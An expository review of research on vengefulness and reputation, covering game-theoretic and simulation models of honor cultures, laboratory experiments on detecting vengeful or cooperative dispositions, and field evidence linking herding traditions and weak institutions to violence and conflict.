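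Abreu and Sethi (2003), in *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, point out that reputation models include players who don't calculate, with no explanation of why selection would keep them. They look for a reason in a model where some bargainers follow a fixed rule and others work out the best thing to do. Calculating lowers fitness slightly because it requires a more sophisticated mind, and bargainers can't see each other's types. Abreu and Sethi find that a population without any rule-followers cannot be evolutionarily stable, however little calculation lowers fitness.

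This may be because, if everybody calculates, someone who always takes one of the actions that calculation recommends does just as well against them and saves the effort of calculating. The saving can also outweigh what a tough chain loses by fighting too long. In the 20-town example, tough chains would do better than ordinary ones if calculating reduced an ordinary chain's fitness by more than about 0.7 out of 28.

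This explains why some people might follow rules, but the rule needn't be vengeful. Someone who always gives way saves just as much effort as someone who always fights. Abreu and Sethi find that stability restricts which rules can coexist and how common each can be. Outcomes can still range from immediate agreement to bargainers wasting everything they had to divide, according to their working paper. Rule-followers are most common when they waste either almost nothing or almost everything.

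## Models of honor cultures where law enforcement is weak

A reputation for revenge is most useful where nobody else will punish a thief. In an *honor culture*, people answer insult or theft with violence to protect a reputation for toughness. Handfield and Thrasher (2019), in *Two of a Kind*, use the term for any culture whose norms sometimes require violence to defend a person's honor. Their examples include feuding Balkan herders, Californian prison gangs and European aristocrats who fought duels. People in these cultures usually recover lost honor through an act of defiance rather than an apology.

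The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen attributed honor cultures to weak law enforcement and easily stolen wealth. Herds are easier to steal than crops because a thief can drive off a whole herd in one night. Where courts and police are weak or far away, herders have to protect their animals themselves. According to Uskul, Cross and colleagues (2024), men in such places needed a reputation for quick, aggressive retaliation to deter thieves. Researchers have tested this explanation on data from herding societies, and they can use models to check whether its reasoning holds.

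### When a name is worth defending

Theorists have studied how reputation affects fighting, as in McElreath's *Reputation and the evolution of conflict* (2003). A variation on the hawk-dove contest, with made-up numbers, gives a rough idea of when defending a reputation is worthwhile.

Suppose challengers come one at a time to take an owner's property, which is worth 2. An owner who gives up gets nothing. An owner who fights keeps the property half the time and suffers an injury worth −4 the other half, for an average of −1. But challengers who have heard that the owner fights stay away, because they would average −1 too, and the owner then keeps the full 2. If a fraction *q* of challengers have heard, a known fighter averages

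2*q* − (1 − *q*) = 3*q* − 1

per challenger. This is positive only if more than a third of challengers know the owner's record. If half of them know it, the owner gets 0.5 per challenger and makes up for the first fight after two more challengers have come. The owner therefore has to expect further challenges, from people who are likely to hear what happened.

More generally, if the property is worth *V* and an injury lowers fitness by *C*, a reputation pays when *q* is greater than (*C* − *V*)/(*C* + *V*). With *C* = 4, the thresholds are:

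| Value of the property | Share of challengers who must know the owner's record |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 14% |

When property is valuable, a reputation is worth defending even where news spreads poorly. If the property is worth more than 4, fighting is worthwhile even if nobody hears about the fight.

Challengers in this example learn an owner's record without effort. Berger and De Silva, in *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, note that earlier models of deterrence make the same assumption. If checking took effort, challengers would stop checking once nearly all owners fought, like the neighbors who had to pay to learn a farmer's type. Some owners who never fight could then survive.

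### A simulation of honor and aggression

*The Evolutionary Basis of Honor Cultures* (Nowak, Gelfand and colleagues, 2016) simulates a population in which each agent follows one of four strategies. Aggressive agents attack those who seem weaker. Honor agents always fight back when challenged, even against someone stronger. Interest agents call the police. Rational agents fight back if they think they are stronger and surrender if they think they are weaker. Each strategy starts with a quarter of the population, and agents deal mostly with their neighbors on a grid.

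Every agent has a certain strength, which serves as its fitness, and a reputation, which is how likely others think it is to stand up to a challenge and win. Everyone knows everyone else's reputation, but nobody knows anyone else's strength. Agents with a better reputation face fewer challenges. Most challenges come from aggressive agents, though honor agents occasionally start one. What happens next depends on the target's response:

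| Target's response | Effect on challenger | Effect on target |
|---|---|---|
| Fights and wins | Loses much strength and some reputation | Loses some strength, gains much reputation |
| Fights and loses | Loses some strength, gains a little reputation | Loses much strength, gains some reputation |
| Gives up | Keeps its strength, gains more reputation than by winning | Loses some strength and much reputation |
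| Calls the police, who come | Loses more strength than in a lost fight, and some reputation | Keeps its strength, loses more reputation than by giving up |
| Calls the police, who don't come | Keeps its strength, gains the most reputation | Loses much strength and much reputation |

Honor agents gain reputation even when defeated, because others see standing up to someone stronger as courageous. Others conclude that interest agents will never fight, so these agents lose reputation even when the police help them.

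Agents die if their strength falls too low, and also die at random from old age. A new agent usually copies the strategy of one of the dead agent's contacts. Occasionally it gets a random strategy instead, so a strategy that has died out can return.

Nowak and colleagues ran ten simulations for each of 5,500 combinations of police effectiveness and environmental toughness. Police effectiveness, the chance that the police intervene successfully when called, ranged from 0% to 100%. Environmental toughness, the percentage of maximum strength that an agent needs to survive, ranged from 5% to 60%.

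Honor agents survived when the police were ineffective, even in very tough environments. When the police were more than 50% effective, very few honor agents remained, even in mild environments. Aggressive agents survived under much the same conditions as honor agents, and when the police were effective, mostly interest and rational agents remained. When Nowak and colleagues ran the simulation without honor agents, only aggressive agents survived where the police were weak.

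### Why honor and aggression rise and fall together

When police were weak, the population went through a repeating cycle. In one run, the police were 5% effective and agents needed 25% of maximum strength to survive. Aggressive agents first spread in clusters. Small groups of honor agents then formed along the edges of these clusters and gradually took them over. Once few aggressive agents were left, rational agents replaced most of the honor agents, perhaps because honor agents keep fighting opponents who are too strong for them. But rational agents surrender to anyone who seems stronger, so aggressive agents could spread again.

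Nowak and colleagues compare this to the rise and fall of fox and rabbit populations. Honor agents correspond to the foxes because they become common after aggressive agents do and decline when aggressive agents become scarce.

Reliable police end the cycle because a challenger who meets them loses more strength than one who loses a fight. Aggressive agents therefore become rarer even if their targets never fight back. Honor agents then have few attackers to deter, so their readiness to fight gains them little.

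The return of the aggressive agents resembles the hawks' invasion in the biological model, which became possible when doves drifted into a population of retaliators. The retaliators couldn't recover, because hawks attacked them as readily as they attacked doves, whereas honor agents can recover because aggressive agents learn to avoid them.

To test how much reputation matters, Nowak and colleagues fixed it at birth for honor agents, who could then no longer improve it by standing up to attackers. Aggressive agents took over wherever the police were weak, and honor agents couldn't survive under any conditions. In this model, willingness to fight helps honor agents only if others learn about it.

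The simulation makes this learning unusually easy. Every agent across the grid immediately knows how each fight affects an agent's reputation. Targets also can't bluff, since only fighting back improves their reputation. And the four strategies don't include fighting only while a reputation is useful, which is what the ordinary chain stores did. Agents that did this might have displaced honor agents.

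Agents learn about each other even more easily in another simulation, *Why is violence high and persistent in deprived communities?*, where everyone knows which agents are ready to fight, including those who have never fought. Most of the violent agents therefore benefit from being feared without having to fight. The paper describes this assumption as restrictive and suggests that a later model could give agents a reputation only after a fight. Violent agents would then have to bear the losses from at least one fight before they were safe.

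### Opportunists who know whom to fear

Hernandez, Cohen and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same researchers, later built a model in which people can also cooperate (*The Importance of Being Unearnest*). It again has four types. Honorables and trusters both cooperate, but only honorables punish those who cheat them. Egoists cheat and retaliate. Opportunists cheat trusters but give honorables and egoists just enough to avoid punishment. There are no police, and a punished cheater always loses more than they gained by cheating.

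These made-up numbers meet the model's conditions. Two cooperators get 1 each. A cheat takes 2 from the victim. A feud lowers each side's payoff by 6, and opportunists offer punishers half of what full cooperation would require.

| Payoff to | Against an honorable | Against a truster | Against an egoist | Against an opportunist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honorable | 1 | 1 | −6 | 0.5 |
| Truster | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
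| Egoist | −6 | 2 | −6 | 1 |
| Opportunist | 0.5 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Without opportunists, trusters do at least as well as honorables against everyone, and they do better against egoists because they don't get into feuds. Opportunists reverse this because they cheat trusters but cooperate, at least partly, with honorables.

Hernandez and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of each version, with payoffs that varied from run to run. The final shares, averaged over all runs, were:

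| Version | Honorables | Trusters | Egoists | Opportunists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four types | 40.5% | 19.1% | 7.3% | 32.7% |
| No opportunists | 3.5% | 78.6% | 16.8% | – |
| No honorables | – | 0% | 27.6% | 70.6% |

The runs behind these averages varied widely, and many ended with one or more types extinct. Still, removing either honorables or opportunists had a large effect. Honorables ended up at about 40% of the population even if opportunists started at just 1%. But when the starting shares were random, honorables finished ahead of opportunists only if they began with roughly a sixth of the population or more.

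The model gives some support to the idea that easily stolen wealth favors honor. When cheating brought larger gains, honorables became slightly more common, because cheats drove out the trusters and honorables took their place. But egoists benefited much more. In a second set of simulations, where punishment could be lighter, harsher punishment made honorables rarer, because it made their feuds more destructive.

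Like visible avengers in the trust game, honorables do better than trusters only because selfish people know exactly who will punish them. Agents in the model can misjudge whether somebody has cheated them, but opportunists never mistake a truster for an honorable. If opportunists couldn't tell the two apart, they would have to treat both the same way, and honorables would lose their only advantage. Trusters would then do at least as well as honorables against everyone and better against egoists, as they do when there are no opportunists.

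### Revenge on outsiders and punishment within the family

In *Honor and Violence*, Thrasher and Handfield (2018) distinguish two kinds of honor violence: revenge against outsiders who have insulted or attacked someone, and what they call purification, which is violence against members of a person's own group who have brought shame on it.

One explanation of revenge uses Kreps and Wilson's chain-store game, with families in place of the chain. A family that fails to retaliate reveals itself as weak. In this model, a family is honorable as long as nobody has proved it weak. Nearly every family can seem honorable, because ordinary families retaliate just as tough ones do.

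This could also explain why feuding families take turns attacking. After each attack, only the family that was attacked needs to restore its reputation, so it makes the next move. In a family, unlike in a single chain store, all members benefit from the shared reputation, but whoever takes revenge runs most of the risk. Thrasher and Handfield suggest that norms of honor solve this problem by shaming relatives who hold back.

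This account requires that people can see what families do but not what their preferences are. If nobody heard about past fights, families couldn't gain a reputation by fighting. If everyone could see which families were truly vengeful, those families would benefit, but the others would gain nothing by imitating them and would have no incentive to take revenge.

The most extreme example of purification is honor killing, in which relatives murder someone, usually a woman, whom they accuse of breaking sexual norms. Thrasher and Handfield argue that the killing can be a *costly signal*, an act that reveals a hidden quality because only those who have that quality gain from it. In societies where marriages are important alliances, one woman's reported transgression can make other families doubt all her relatives. Punishing her is meant to reassure those families.

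In the model, marriage is worth 1 to a family with no further transgressions to hide. It is worth less to a family with other secrets, because the marriage may fail if they come out. Suppose it is worth 0.6 to such a family, and the punishment lowers the punishing family's own payoff by 0.8, not counting what the victim suffers. A family with nothing more to hide then gains 0.2 by punishing, while a family with secrets loses 0.2. Only the first kind of family punishes, so others have reason to believe that a family that does so has nothing more to hide.

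The difference in how much the two families value marriage depends on the chance that secrets will come out later. If that chance is small, marriage might be worth 0.95 to the family with secrets, and the signal would work only if the sacrifice were between 0.95 and 1. If secrets never came out, both families would value marriage equally and the signal couldn't distinguish them. The signal would also fail if others didn't hear about the punishment. Thrasher and Handfield point out that most killers in reported cases seek some publicity, but they concede that some families conceal a transgression instead, and that researchers don't know how extreme honor violence typically is.

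Thrasher and Handfield classify duels with purification, even though duels look like revenge. European aristocrats who fought duels usually had courts to protect their property, so weak law doesn't explain the practice well. Following the economists Douglas Allen and Clyde Reed, Thrasher and Handfield argue that duels showed who could be trusted. Men had more reason to risk their lives for a good name if they stood to gain a great deal from political patronage.

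### When different kinds of reputation meet

Societies can also discourage cheating by keeping track of who has cheated rather than who has taken revenge. *Culture Clash* (Fouka and Schläpfer, 2022) models what happens when these two systems meet. People in large groups are paired to play a prisoner's dilemma, after which each can punish the other. They rarely meet the same person twice, but members of an honor group can learn whether a partner has punished cheats in the past. Members of the other kind of group can learn whether a partner has cooperated, and they avoid known cheats.

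Either system can sustain cooperation within a group. Suppose cheating adds 2 to someone's payoff. In an honor group, a partner known for revenge might then take away 3. In the other kind of group, the cheat might lose 3 because later partners stay away. In both cases, the cheat ends up with 1 less than if they had cooperated.

But when someone from the honor group meets someone from the other group, who doesn't punish, cheating brings 2 and no revenge. The cheat's own group doesn't mind either, since it keeps track only of whether its members punish. Members of the honor group therefore cheat, and members of the other group learn to avoid them. Two honor groups can cooperate with each other, because their members punish outsiders to look tough at home. Two groups that both keep track of cheating can also cooperate.

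Sharing information between mismatched groups doesn't solve the problem. Someone from the honor group may learn that a stranger has always cooperated, but this gives them no reason to fear the stranger's revenge. In this model, the information people have about each other must be accurate and must also concern something that affects how they will act.

Fouka and Schläpfer looked for these effects in real societies, using the prevalence of revenge in a society's folklore as a rough measure of punishment-based reputation. In Europe, children of immigrants were more likely to say they belonged to a group that suffers discrimination if revenge was more prominent in the folklore of their family's country of origin than in the host country's. In Africa and Asia, governments and rebel groups from different ethnic groups were more likely to be in conflict if the prevalence of revenge in their folklore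 differed more. A difference one standard deviation larger was associated with a probability of conflict 0.25 standard deviations higher.

Both patterns persisted when Fouka and Schläpfer accounted for several other cultural differences, including how often folklore featured violence or cheating. But the model assumes that people keep track of who takes revenge, and stories about revenge don't show whether they did.

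## Laboratory evidence on reading and fearing vengeful people

In the visible-type models, vengefulness benefits the vengeful person because strangers recognize it and behave better. Experimenters have tested whether people can read each other's dispositions, whether an angry face changes what others do, and whether a record of fighting deters challengers. Most of their subjects were students playing for small sums, and most of the work on reading dispositions concerns cooperation rather than revenge.

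### Predicting a partner's choice after a conversation

In 1993 Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested the claim that people can recognize cooperators. Ninety-nine strangers talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing that each would then play a prisoner's dilemma with the other two for up to $3 a game. They also predicted each other's choices and were right more often than chance.

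Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, combined this experiment with the five similar ones they knew of, three of which they had run themselves. The six experiments had about 700 participants, who made nearly 1,400 predictions. The odds that a participant would predict cooperation were 2.19 times as high when the partner went on to cooperate as when the partner defected. For example, if participants expected 60% of defectors to cooperate, they would expect about 77% of cooperators to do so.

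In one of the new studies, where partners would learn each other's choices, the odds ratio was 4.00. In another it was 0.90, no better than chance. Sparks and colleagues tentatively suggest that people in that study may have learned too little about each partner because its groups were the largest.

Frank's subjects could also discuss the coming game and make promises about it, so they may have been judging whether a promise was sincere rather than what sort of person was making it. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, removed this clue by telling 105 students about the prisoner's dilemma only after they had chatted for ten minutes in groups of three strangers. The students predicted each other's choices no better than chance. Four gestures that an earlier experiment had linked to selfish play, including crossed arms and face-touching,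 did not predict defection either. Other students who watched the conversations on video, without knowing that a game would follow, did slightly better, but they were reliably accurate only about people of the opposite sex.

A thief assessing a farmer is more like these students than like Frank's subjects, because the farmer doesn't yet know there is anything to make promises about.

### Judging strangers from photographs

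In *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022) tested what people can learn from a face alone. They photographed 31 people who had played a trust game in Zurich, then showed the pictures to students, who decided whether to send each person 10 Swiss francs. The experimenters tripled any money sent, and the receiver could return any amount.

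The 56 students who saw unaltered photographs earned an average of 257 francs over 31 rounds. They could have expected 260 by choosing at random and 310 by never trusting anyone. In a second study, 266 students earned money for accurately predicting how much each person had returned, but their predictions were unrelated to the true amounts. The statistical analysis favored the conclusion that people had no ability to predict these amounts, which is a stronger result than failing to detect one.

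The students still relied on faces. When Jaeger and colleagues used software to make faces look more trustworthy rather than less, the odds that students would trust them were 2.7 times as high. The review *Face evaluation* (2025) describes judgments of trustworthiness as a proxy for a general impression of whether a face looks good or bad, closely related to emotional expressions. People might therefore be wary of someone with a harsh face, whatever that person's temper.

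*Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions* (2021) reports two meta-analyses with slightly more favorable results. Across faces, the correlation between looking trustworthy and being trustworthy was 0.14, so looks accounted for about 2% of the variation. The other analysis measured how accurately people judged the faces, and found a correlation of 0.27. According to the paper, this accuracy is too modest to be of practical use. But people judged aggressiveness more accurately than honesty or financial reciprocity, so a readiness for revenge might be easier to see than a readiness to cooperate.

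### Recognizing who will refuse an unfair offer

Van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues (2014) tested this more directly in *Predictably Angry* with the ultimatum game, in which refusing an unfair offer is a small act of revenge. A proposer divided €9 with a responder, keeping either €7 or €4. The responder could accept the split or reject it, which left both with nothing.

The experimenters photographed and filmed 131 responders in Tilburg before telling them about the game. Of the 69 who then got the low offer, 20 refused it. In Amsterdam, 304 observers looked at pairs of responders, one who had refused and one who had accepted, and tried to pick the refuser. They earned €5 for each correct answer in four randomly chosen pairs. Random guesses would be right half the time.

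| What observers saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 54.8% |
| Photographs, when the refuser was among the angriest quarter | 61.8% |
| Silent videos | 51.7% |
| Photographs or videos of people who had only stated in advance which offers they would refuse | 50.5% |

The first two results were better than chance, and the last two were not. The published version of *Predictably Angry* reports that observers did 10% better than random guessing, or about 55 correct answers in 100 instead of 50. Their failure with people who stated their refusals in advance suggests that they could detect a hot temper but not a settled policy of refusing bad offers.

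The result for the angriest refusers is weaker than it looks. The cameras captured the immediate reactions of only 25 of the people who got the low offer. For the other 44, van Leeuwen and colleagues estimated anger mainly from facial asymmetry, the one trait that predicted anger among the 25. So the finding is largely that observers did best with asymmetrical faces. Always picking the more asymmetrical face would have given the right answer 69% of the time, which is surprisingly often. A pilot sample of 28 responders showed a similar pattern, but the researchers found this trait by searching through several, so it needs testing on new faces.

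Even a real ability to read faces may be too weak to help the people who refuse. Since 29% of responders turned down the low offer, a proposer who made it could expect 0.71 × €7, or €4.97. The fair offer brought only €4. Making the fair offer pays only if the chance of refusal is above 3/7, or 43%. Suppose proposers could judge a single face with 54.8% accuracy, which is generous, because choosing between two faces is easier. The chance that someone who looked like a refuser would in fact refuse is then

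(0.29 × 0.548) / (0.29 × 0.548 + 0.71 × 0.452) = 0.33.

That is still below 43%, so a self-interested proposer would make the low offer to everyone. Looking like a refuser would bring no benefit unless accuracy reached about 65%.

The trust game is similarly demanding. With *v* = 2, betrayal leaves an avenger 4 worse off than cooperation does, but a materialist only 2 worse off. Avengers therefore do better than materialists only if partners betray them less than half as often. If partners betray everyone who looks harmless, they must judge more than two-thirds of people correctly for avengers to do better. For the mildest avengers who still deter betrayal, the threshold is about 56%.

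Van Leeuwen and colleagues are more optimistic, citing Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's result that even slight observability can change which preferences survive. But that result assumes nobody mistakes one type for another, and impressions from faces are often wrong. Weak impressions could matter more where people can adjust their behavior by small amounts, for example if proposers could offer a few cents more to someone who looked slightly more likely to refuse.

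Faces become more informative once the proposer has made an offer. Rossi, Fasel and Sanfey (2011), in *Inscrutable games?*, filmed 60 people playing the ultimatum game and trained software on their expressions between seeing an offer and answering it. The software predicted the answer with 66% accuracy, but these expressions came too late to deter the proposer.

Other evidence casts doubt on whether anger drives refusals. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* compared the ordinary game with one in which the proposer kept their share even if the offer was refused. People showed stronger anger at unfair offers in the second game but refused them much less often, and facial anger did not predict refusal. This fits the models' vengeful type, who wants to harm the wrongdoer. It fits Frank's theory less well, because a considered wish to punish someone need not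 show in the face. However, some people do refuse when only they will lose by it. Van Leeuwen and colleagues mention a 2009 experiment in which Yamagishi and others found this and attributed it to anger.

### Whether an angry face brings a better offer

An angry face can influence people even if it is a poor guide to what someone will do. In 2014 Lawrence Reed, Peter DeScioli and Steven Pinker tested this in an online ultimatum game over $1. The study had 870 participants, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Angry Faces Back Up Verbal Threats, Making Them Seem More Credible*. Before making an offer, proposers read the responder's demand for either half the money or at least 70%, and watched a short video of her face, which was either angry or neutral.

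Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, report that proposers offered more on average to a woman who demanded 70% when her face was angry. When she demanded half, her expression made no difference. They conclude that anger makes a doubtful threat more believable, since a general wish to appease an angry person should have raised offers in both cases. This inference is reasonable but not certain, because proposers who were already willing to give half had no reason to offer more when she demanded only half, so anger was less able to raise offers.

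The responder was an actress with a prepared message who never had to decide whether to refuse an offer. The experiment therefore shows that anger can work as a threat without any vengefulness behind it, which is what a mimic needs. The proposers could not test her or ask anyone how she had behaved before.

Untrained people may be able to do the same. When van Leeuwen and colleagues asked responders to act out anger for the camera, software detected no difference in the intensity of anger between those who later refused the low offer and those who accepted it. This gives no sign that vengeful people are better at looking angry on purpose. It doesn't prove that the accepters could have fooled a proposer, because the software measured how angry a face looked, not how convincing it was.

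When responders are real and not acting, proposers seem to misjudge from their appearance how low an offer they will accept. Van Leeuwen and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Jaschke, Primes and Koppensteiner in which proposers saw photographs of the people they were bargaining with. Trustworthy-looking responders got higher offers, although they were no more or less willing than others to accept a low one. Dominant-looking responders would settle for less than other people, but proposers did not take advantage of this.

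In a prisoner's dilemma that Reed and DeScioli describe, people who smiled more while talking to their partners were more likely to cooperate, but their smiles did not reliably make the partners cooperate. The partners may have doubted the smiles, or they may have believed them and seen a chance to exploit a cooperator.

### Fighting for a reputation

Some people take revenge even when it would do little for their reputation. In the Tilburg experiment, proposers and responders sat in separate rooms and played with each partner only once, yet 20 of the 69 people who received a low offer gave up €2 to punish a stranger. Their refusals look like a taste for revenge but could also be a habit from ordinary life, where other people usually find out what someone has done. Sparks and colleagues doubt that subjects ever treat a laboratory game as completely anonymous, citing studies in which pictures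 of eyes made people more generous.

Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, had subjects play a version of the chain-store game, which gave them a reason to build a reputation. One monopolist faced eight challengers in turn. "Strong" monopolists earned more by fighting a challenger, while "weak" ones earned more in any single round by giving way. Weak monopolists often fought every challenger in the early rounds.

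They did this even when the experimenters had created no strong monopolists. Selten's reasoning rules this out, but in Kreps and Wilson's model, with the payoffs from the earlier example, a 0.4% chance that the monopolist is tough is enough to keep out the first of eight challengers. Subjects could easily arrive with that much suspicion, since they know from experience that some people enjoy a fight. The economists Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt, who also ran reputation experiments, called such beliefs "homemade".

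Homemade suspicion is a convenient explanation, but it doesn't make the whole model fit the evidence. Jung and colleagues rejected several of Kreps and Wilson's predictions and found important departures from more general versions of the theory. Their subjects behaved as though a record of fighting was worth having, but they did not follow the equilibrium closely.

Studies of predatory pricing, in which an established seller cuts prices to drive out a rival, have had mixed results. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) describe one study that found no predatory pricing, even in very favorable conditions, and a 1988 study by Harrison that did. Goeree and Gomez could not reproduce Harrison's result with the same design, but they succeeded with a simpler one. In a classroom version, established sellers only sometimes ended up with a monopoly. Perhaps people fight for a reputation mainly when the game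 makes that option obvious.

The chain-store experiments support the idea that reputations come from past acts, since challengers did not need to read anyone's character. But they cannot show how real avengers fare. The experimenters paid strong monopolists more for fighting than for giving way, so these players lost nothing by being tough, whereas an avenger gives up fitness with each act of revenge. The stakes were also small. A weak monopolist who fought and failed lost part of an afternoon's earnings, and a student who refused an unfair offer lost the price of a coffee. People might fight less readily if they could lose a herd or be killed, or more readily if their families depended on a reputation for toughness.

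## Field evidence from herding societies and shared resources

Many field studies of revenge test the theory that honor cultures develop where wealth is easy to steal and law enforcement is weak. Much of the early research concerned the American South.

### Insults and homicide in the American South

In *Culture of Honor*, Nisbett and Cohen (1996) traced the American South's high rate of violence to settlers from poor, lawless herding country on the fringes of Britain. Nisbett explains in the University Record's *English cavaliers responsible for Southern predisposition to violence* that herders use public quarrels to show thieves they are tough. In this theory, a man who lets a small insult pass invites bigger wrongs.

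Homicide records and surveys fit this theory. Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, in *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor*, report that southern white men commit more homicides than northern ones in arguments and conflicts, but not during robberies or burglaries. In surveys, southern white men were no more likely than northern ones to approve of violence in general, but were more likely to approve of it in self-defense or in reply to an insult.

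Cohen and colleagues then staged insults at the University of Michigan. They recruited white male students who had grown up in the North or the South. As some of the students walked down a hallway, a man working for the experimenters bumped into them and called them an "asshole". The rest walked down the hallway without being insulted. In the first experiment, 83 students then wrote an ending to a story in which a man sees an acquaintance try to kiss his fiancée. The table gives the share who ended it with violence or a threat of violence.

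| | Insulted | Not insulted |
|---|---|---|
| Southerners | 75% | 20% |
| Northerners | 41% | 55% |

The insult seems to have made southerners quicker to react to another provocation, but it did not make them more hostile in neutral tasks, such as judging the emotions in photographs of faces.

In a second experiment, with 173 students, the stress hormone cortisol rose by 79% in insulted southerners and by 33% to 42% in the other groups. Cohen and colleagues expected an insult in front of witnesses to have a larger effect than a private one, but it did not. That suggests the southerners were reacting to more than what others would think of them. Their response is closer to that of the models' vengeful type, who wants to retaliate whether or not anyone is watching, although a rise in cortisol doesn't show that they would have retaliated.

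These experiments found a difference between regions, but they can't establish that herding caused it. Researchers have also attributed it to the South's heat, poverty and history of slavery, and Cohen and colleagues accept that there is evidence for all three. The evidence on herding is mixed. *Socio-Ecological Roots of Cultures of Honor* (Uskul and Cross, 2020) describes studies that found more homicides by white men in the South's old herding regions than in its farming regions. But it also describes one by Chu and colleagues that found no such difference after accounting for poverty among whites.

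### Scots-Irish settlers and weak local institutions

*A History of Violence* (Grosjean 2014) uses the 1790 census, which recorded settlers' origins for 147 counties, to compare each county's share of Scots and Ulster Scots (the "Scots-Irish") with its homicide rate in 2000–2007. In the Deep South, the Scots-Irish made up only about 3% of the average county's population in 1790. Each additional percentage point there was associated with a 25% higher rate of homicide by white offenders, or 18% higher when Grosjean compared counties within the same state. Grosjean found no such link in the North.

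Poverty is an unlikely explanation, because places with more Scots-Irish settlers tended to have higher incomes and literacy. German settlers arrived at about the same time and for similar reasons, but their numbers did not predict homicide. In the Deep South, Scots-Irish settlement predicted killings between acquaintances but not robbery, as we would expect if the killings arose from quarrels over reputation. But the Deep South results rest on only about 40 counties, and the effect is surprisingly large for such a small group. The Scots-Irish may have set the standard of behavior for their neighbors, or their numbers may be correlated with some other cause that Grosjean did not measure.

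Grosjean used two rough measures of local institutions: how long a county had existed by 1790, since counties ran the courts and jails and hired the sheriffs, and the number of newspapers per person in 1840. Scots-Irish settlement was associated with more homicide only where these institutions were weak. Yet historical records suggest that in the early nineteenth century the Scots-Irish were as violent in New England as in Virginia. Their tradition of violence apparently died out where institutions were strong, as simulations of honor cultures predict. It has been fading even in the South, where the link between settlement and homicide was much stronger in the early twentieth century and has weakened steadily since the early 1980s.

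Grosjean's evidence gives less support to the idea that easily stolen wealth matters. The number of sheep and hogs per person in 1840 did not predict violence on its own, but Scots-Irish settlement had a stronger effect in southern counties with more livestock.

### Herding and armed conflict around the world

Cao, Enke and colleagues (2025) tested the herding theory worldwide in *Herding, Armed Conflict, and a Culture of Honor*. They used the Ethnographic Atlas, a database of how ethnic groups lived before industrialization. For each of 1,127 groups, they took the share of subsistence that came from animals and counted it as herding if the main animal was one taken to pasture, such as sheep, cattle or camels. The average share was 14%. They then matched the location of each modern conflict to the language people speak there, and each language to a group in the Atlas.

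Cao and colleagues compared language groups within the same country and found more conflict among those with a stronger herding tradition. A group whose ancestors got 15 percentage points more of their subsistence from herding scored about a tenth of a standard deviation higher for conflict. For a group with many conflicts, that is roughly 15% more of them. The conflict data cover 1989 to 2016 and exclude wars between states. Many of the events are small, and the median conflict involving government forces killed two people.

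The difference in conflict between herding groups and others hardly changed when Cao and colleagues accounted for population density, ethnic divisions, rugged terrain, economic development, religion and exclusion from political power. Herding groups that stayed in one place also had more conflict, and the difference appeared both in and out of the growing season, which suggests that crop damage from seasonal migration is not the whole cause.

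The timing of the conflicts suggests retaliation. Groups with a herding tradition had considerably more conflicts than other groups after a year with conflict, but they were no more likely to have one after a year without. The effect was strongest in the first ten days after an event and disappeared after about 40 days. But fighting can also continue because neither side has won, so a series of clashes doesn't prove revenge.

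Cao and colleagues looked for revenge more directly by searching the descriptions of about 130,000 conflict events in Africa for words such as "retaliation". In one event, soldiers killed a young man for looting, and his group killed ten soldiers and policemen in return. A strong herding tradition made a group more likely to have had at least one conflict whose description mentioned revenge, but not more likely to have had only conflicts whose descriptions did not mention it.

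This comparison is of limited use because groups with more conflicts would tend to end up in the revenge category even if they were no more vengeful than others. Only 1.5% of the descriptions mentioned revenge. If every conflict had the same chance of such a mention, a group with 10 conflicts would have a 14% chance of at least one, and a group with 100 would have a 78% chance. Cao and colleagues also compared individual events, which avoids this problem, and found that descriptions that mentioned herders were more likely to mention revenge.

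Surveys give weaker support. In the Global Preferences Survey, about 80,000 people in 76 countries reported how willing they were to punish unfair treatment, and whether they would take revenge at the first opportunity even at some loss to themselves. Where herding ancestry was one standard deviation higher, people scored about 7% of a standard deviation higher on a measure combining these answers. The link was weakest, and only marginally significant, for the revenge question. The survey data did not include ethnicity, so Cao and colleagues had to use the average ancestry of each person's region.

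Older sources show a similar pattern. Herding peoples' folktales contain more punishment and revenge than other peoples' do. In a sample of 60 societies, those that relied more on herding were more accepting of violence against outsiders, but not clearly of violence within the local community. This does not fit neatly with Grosjean's finding about killings between acquaintances, and suggests that honor norms may differ between the two settings.

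### Whether revenge norms deter attacks

Cao and colleagues suggest that a reputation for revenge deters many attacks on herding groups, but that misunderstandings and shortsighted leaders still start some fights, which revenge then prolongs. Herding groups therefore need not have less conflict overall. This resembles the trust game with mistakes, where avengers bear the losses from revenge only when deterrence has failed.

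But deterrence should also make first attacks rarer, and herding groups had about as many as other groups. Perhaps herders are more tempting targets for thieves, and deterrence only offsets this. The result would be the same if herders were no more tempting to attack and revenge norms deterred nobody.

Two findings hint that people in honor cultures try not to provoke each other. Cao and colleagues point out that southerners in the insult experiments were more polite than northerners until someone insulted them. In the global survey, people with more herding ancestry were also more likely to believe that others have good intentions. Cao and colleagues suggest that people may take more care to avoid wronging others where a wrong can start a spiral of violence, but they thought of this explanation only after seeing the result.

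### Who punishes overuse of a shared resource

A herder who avenges a theft protects his own animals, while someone who punishes overuse of a fishery protects everyone who fishes there. Sethi and Somanathan motivated their model of enforcers with several field studies, including three that differ in who does the punishing.

In Maine, James Acheson studied groups of lobster fishermen who claim stretches of water and keep outsiders away. They warn an intruder first, and destroy his gear if he keeps coming back. Destroying gear is illegal, so one fisherman usually does it in secret. Secrecy protects him from the police and from revenge, but it also prevents him from building a personal reputation for toughness. The group gains the reputation instead, because intruders need to know only that someone in it will act.

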